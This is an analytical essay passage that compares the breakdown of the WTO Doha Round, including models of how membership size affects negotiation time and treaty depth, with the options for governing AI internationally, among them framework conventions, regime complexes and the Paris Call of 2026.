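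The model can also include more parties, each with its own conditions for ratification, which can rule out deals and cannot add any. But when Evenett splits the South into China and everyone else, the differences between the two do not cause the deadlock on their own. The model does not estimate how strong each pressure was, so it cannot show how much the number of members mattered in practice. Evenett doubts that any factor was solely responsible.

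### Do talks with more countries take longer?

Eight completed rounds are too few for a statistical test. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, therefore studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. These took an average of 28 months from the announcement of talks to the deal.

They used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the chance that talks still under way will conclude at a given moment:

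h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is that chance at time t, h₀(t) is its baseline level, and each β measures the effect of one factor x. Moser and Rose estimated β at −0.642 for the logarithm of the number of countries, with a standard error of 0.13. Doubling the number of countries therefore multiplies the chance of concluding by 2 to the power of −0.642, or about 0.64, a reduction of 36%. Including countries from more than one region cuts the chance by about half.

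By a rough calculation, going from 19 countries to 125 would reduce the chance of concluding a round to about 30% of its earlier level. If that chance stayed constant over time, talks would last about 3.4 times as long. The Uruguay Round lasted 11 times as long as the 1947 round, so the wider agenda and other causes would have to account for another factor of about 3.4. This calculation stretches a result about regional deals to worldwide ones, but it suggests that the number of countries had a substantial effect, though it doesn't explain the whole delay.

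The estimate was also statistically indistinguishable from zero in one of the paper's checks. When Moser and Rose controlled simultaneously for the involvement of a trade bloc, of the EU and of the United States, it fell to −0.504, with a standard error of 0.37. One possible reason is that a bloc adds many signatories to an agreement but may negotiate as one party.

Moser and Rose concluded that the prospects for worldwide trade talks were poor. But they studied only signed agreements, so their results can show what delays a successful negotiation, not why others fail. Negotiations between few countries also fail. Evenett mentions that talks between the United States and South Africa broke down, and that the United States and Switzerland never got beyond initial discussions.

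The content of an agreement also matters. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another study of trade negotiations, found that agreements with more provisions beyond ordinary WTO commitments took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. This fits the Uruguay and Doha rounds, in which the agenda and the membership grew together.

### Does breadth cost depth?

A large membership might also weaken an agreement. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in 1998 using a model. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) presents a simplified version, in which eleven states differ in how much pollution they want to allow and vote on one limit for everybody. If all eleven take part, the majority settles on the sixth-strictest state's preferred limit. If only the five strictest take part, they settle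 on the third-strictest state's preferred limit, which is tougher.

Gilligan shows that this result depends on requiring the same limit for every state. In his model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member. A reluctant state can then join with a modest commitment without weakening anyone else's, and the trade-off disappears. He gives the example of GATT, whose founders invited a wide range of states and did not exclude any for being too protectionist.

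Each model fits part of the Doha Round. Tariff cuts resemble Gilligan's case, because each member has its own list of tariffs and the 2008 draft asked different groups for different cuts. The special safeguard is closer to the earlier model, because the negotiators sought one threshold for all developing countries. A figure that satisfied India would also have applied to every other developing country that imported American crops. Separate thresholds might have eased the dispute, but they would have given the negotiators more to agree on.

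Gilligan's model also differs from the WTO in that, if a state rejects a proposal, the next proposal can leave that state out. WTO negotiators could not drop India from the round.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov offer a possible compromise between the two views. They argue that large groups of states give up depth in their first trade agreement because their aims differ so much, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements.

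Evidence from environmental treaties is more encouraging for large institutions. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global treaties to see which features affected how many countries ratified them. It treated depth as several separate features instead of a single scale. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance attracted more countries, as did those with procedures for settling disputes.

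Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to water down a treaty to attract members. But their finding is about countries deciding whether to join a finished treaty, and the Doha negotiators never finished one. As Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, governments may never conclude treaties on the hardest problems, and the data do not include those failures.

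## How far does the lesson carry over to AI institutions?

Negotiators on AI would bargain over systems that a few companies build in private, rather than over tariffs, which governments set and publish. Some of the problems that stalled the Doha Round would therefore be milder for AI, and others would be worse.

### Who would have to agree

In July 2008, the bargaining narrowed to seven WTO members. For the most advanced AI, it might narrow to two countries, the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes them as far ahead of the rest of the world. It cites a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a figure of $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States. Most developing countries depend on one or the other for the technology.

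A deal between two governments could cover most frontier AI development, while a body that needed everyone's consent would give a veto to well over a hundred states that build no such systems. This difference strengthens the warning against a worldwide body that decides by consensus. It does not show that a small group would succeed, since seven governments failed to reach agreement in the 2008 Doha talks.

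The number of countries that matter could also grow. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) points out that governments cannot easily restrict access to many AI models to people within their borders. Rules for the leading developers would not cover everyone who can use or modify the models they release.

Governments also have less control over AI than over tariffs. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions, and regulators often have to rely on what those companies report. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Regulators' limited information and resources are a reason to pool scarce experts in one body, which slightly weakens the Doha Round's warning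 against centralisation.

### What each side could offer

Rich countries used to cut tariffs because their exporters gained access to foreign markets in return. AI safety has no equally obvious exchange. A country that restrains its own developers bears the loss itself, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Most countries also have no frontier developers to restrain in return.

The United States and China could each agree to hold back if the other did, but each would want to check that the other was complying. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' training processes or confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Tariffs are much easier to check, because governments publish them and exporters complain if they are overcharged.

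Poorer countries want access to AI chips, which richer ones could provide. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of these chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* suggests that a treaty could reserve certain AI benefits for countries that meet its obligations, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian nuclear technology.

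Such an exchange might attract many states, but it would tie safety rules to technology transfer. Links like this allowed one dispute to hold up the whole Doha package, so in this respect the warning is stronger for AI than for trade.

### If a major power stays out

A trade agreement is still useful to its members if a large economy stays out, which is one reason governments turned to regional deals during the Doha years. An AI safety agreement without the United States or China would leave much of the most advanced development unregulated. Its members would remain exposed to accidents and attacks from outside, and their restraint might help the outsider get ahead.

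Participation by the major powers therefore matters more in AI than in trade. This weakens the warning, in which broad membership is mainly a source of delay. But a consensus rule would not solve the problem, because a reluctant power could join and then block decisions.

The alternative is to use market access to put pressure on countries that stay out. Villalobos and Maas suggest that treaty members could require foreign companies to meet safety standards before selling in members' markets. They hope for something like the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere follow EU rules to sell in Europe. Wilkinson and colleagues are less hopeful, because they found that this effect had yet to appear in AI and that many governments that might have copied the EU had turned elsewhere.

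Villalobos and Maas think two rival treaties might emerge if there is no shared one. The United States and its allies could agree on safety rules light enough to protect their lead. Developing countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, could respond with a treaty that required stricter risk controls and a share of the benefits.

### Speed and the cost of failure

AI changes much faster than trade did during the Doha talks. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Better reporting may account for some of the increase. Still, AI talks that began in 2019 and lasted as long as the Doha talks had by July 2008 would have ended in late 2025, under a mandate written before ChatGPT was released.

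The warning carries over most clearly here. Villalobos and Maas add that haste is also dangerous, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend that a poor one could lock in its rules for decades.

Failure would also do more harm in AI governance. When the Doha talks collapsed, existing trade rules and tariff ceilings stayed in force, so governments could abandon the talks without much immediate loss. There are few binding international rules on AI to fall back on. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but Villalobos and Maas note that it makes exceptions for private companies, national security and defence. States outside the original group can join only if all the parties agree.

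A failed AI round would thus leave more of the problem ungoverned, which makes the warning more serious. Failure could also be less likely, because governments with nothing to fall back on have more reason to compromise. But they would have to believe that failure would harm them, and Wilkinson and colleagues think governments still understand its consequences poorly.

### The WTO as a model

The World Internet Conference draws nearly the opposite lesson from the WTO. Its report proposes a system for AI centred on the United Nations. The report praises the WTO for balancing many interests through consensus and recommends the WTO's dispute settlement as a model for enforceable rulings on AI.

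A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel, normally of three experts, to rule on the complaint. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. The final ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it in proportion to the harm.

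The WTO's dispute system was a real achievement. Members brought hundreds of disputes, and for 24 years even the largest economies could lose a case without being able to block the result. But the system worked because the WTO had reversed its consensus rule for rulings, so that a ruling took effect unless there was a consensus to reject it. It is therefore odd to praise the dispute system and consensus decision-making as parts of one model.

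Appointing Appellate Body members still required consensus under the ordinary rule, so the United States could block appointments and leave the body without a quorum from December 2019. A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which leaves the ruling without legal force. None of the four groups discussing WTO reform in autumn 2026 deals specifically with dispute settlement.

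In 2020 the EU, China and several other members preserved part of the WTO's appeals system by agreeing to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. The arrangement binds only the members that join, and the United States, which had disabled the original system, has not joined.

Even a working Appellate Body would be difficult to replicate in AI governance. Judges need rules to interpret, and governments have agreed on few for AI. Retaliatory tariffs pressure a government after it has broken a rule, which could be too late if the breach caused a serious accident. The World Internet Conference report also recommends inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and scientific assessments like those of the UN's climate panel. These seem more useful at an early stage, because governments could start assessing risks before agreeing on detailed rules.

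### Alternatives to one all-purpose body

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. It would state shared objectives and create a secretariat and a regular conference of member states. Members could then conclude a protocol on testing AI models, for example, without first agreeing on how to share AI's benefits. This would avoid the Doha rule that nothing was agreed until everything was. Members could also add protocols for new problems without amending the main treaty.

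The weakness of this design is the wait for the protocols. Villalobos and Maas compare when several environmental conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force:

| Convention | Later agreement | Time between entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
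| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

The ozone treaties show that the second stage can be quick. However, they covered a narrow group of chemicals for which industry could develop substitutes. AI, like those chemicals, has few leading producers, but they have no safer substitute they could simply switch to.

To reduce the delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. The convention would set detailed obligations wherever states already agree, possibly including bans on certain dangerous systems, and leave the rest for protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly set detailed rules on transport and left liability for later.

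They would also oblige members to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by fixed dates. Members of the Doha Round repeatedly missed their deadlines, which gives reason to doubt that dates would help much. Members would also have no duty to agree, so if their conference decided by consensus, a single objector could still block a protocol.

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded. They expect a regime complex, in which different bodies build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security, with none in charge of the others.

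Each body could have a membership suited to its task, and a veto in one would not stop work in the others. This would avoid both tying all the issues together in one package, as Doha did, and needing everyone's consent. But Klein and Patrick acknowledge that the bodies could leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that dissatisfied states could set up rivals. They point to cyberspace, where disagreement among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation.

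The WTO's experience after 2008 supports only part of the case against centralised AI governance. Members made progress by negotiating on customs procedures and fisheries separately, but they did so inside one organisation with a permanent staff. This supports separate negotiations more than it supports separate institutions. A framework convention would also allow several negotiations within one organisation.

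Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, focuses more on how any such arrangement would adapt. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, he distinguishes changes in how people use AI and how it affects society, changes that AI causes in international law, and political changes among the institutions that govern AI. He argues that many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to all three.

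A similar political change hurt the Doha Round, as the United States came to reject lenient terms for China. A treaty with regular reviews of which countries owe which duties might avoid this, though countries that stood to lose from the reviews would have a reason to resist them.

### Whether design is the problem

Wilkinson and colleagues believe the main obstacle is conflicting interests, and they doubt that any of these designs would remove it. They think it "cannot be resolved with better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles". The United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China will not allow the inspections that would make limits credible, and middle powers want investment and access to the technology. Consensus at the UN also tends to reduce agreements to what the most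 reluctant members will accept.

This fits the July 2008 meeting, since a differently organised WTO would still have had to reconcile the same few large economies. But design had some effect, because removing easier subjects from the package later helped members agree on them.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. They want governments to prepare by drafting modular treaties and agreeing which risks are unacceptable.

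The Doha Round is a counterexample. The same financial crisis prompted G20 leaders to call for a trade breakthrough by the end of 2008, but the talks failed. Stricter banking rules were an obvious response to a banking crisis, whereas a trade deal would have done little about its causes. A crisis might therefore help AI negotiators only if AI had clearly caused it and the proposed rules clearly addressed the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves caution that crises do not reliably produce good governance.

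### The broad and narrow routes in 2026

The UN is trying to include every country. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all of them, and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give them the same evidence. At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres called on member states to develop, within a year, a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

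It is too early to judge the response. WTO members gave themselves about three years to finish the Doha Round and failed, so one year is ambitious. It might be enough for a convention with general duties, but the United States and China are most likely to disagree about two details, baselines and verification.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an example of the narrow route. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that adopted it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration was open to new signatories, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

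This was faster than a WTO round, and parts of the text are fairly specific. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

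The small group therefore moved faster, but its commitments were not much stricter. In theory, a few willing states should be able to agree on stricter limits than a large group could, but these states agreed on none. The membership also weakens the promises they did make. Developers commit to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies and the United States did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but his government has so far preferred a different approach. In September, technology executives brought together by President Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration either.

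Direct talks between the United States and China include the two governments that matter most. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.
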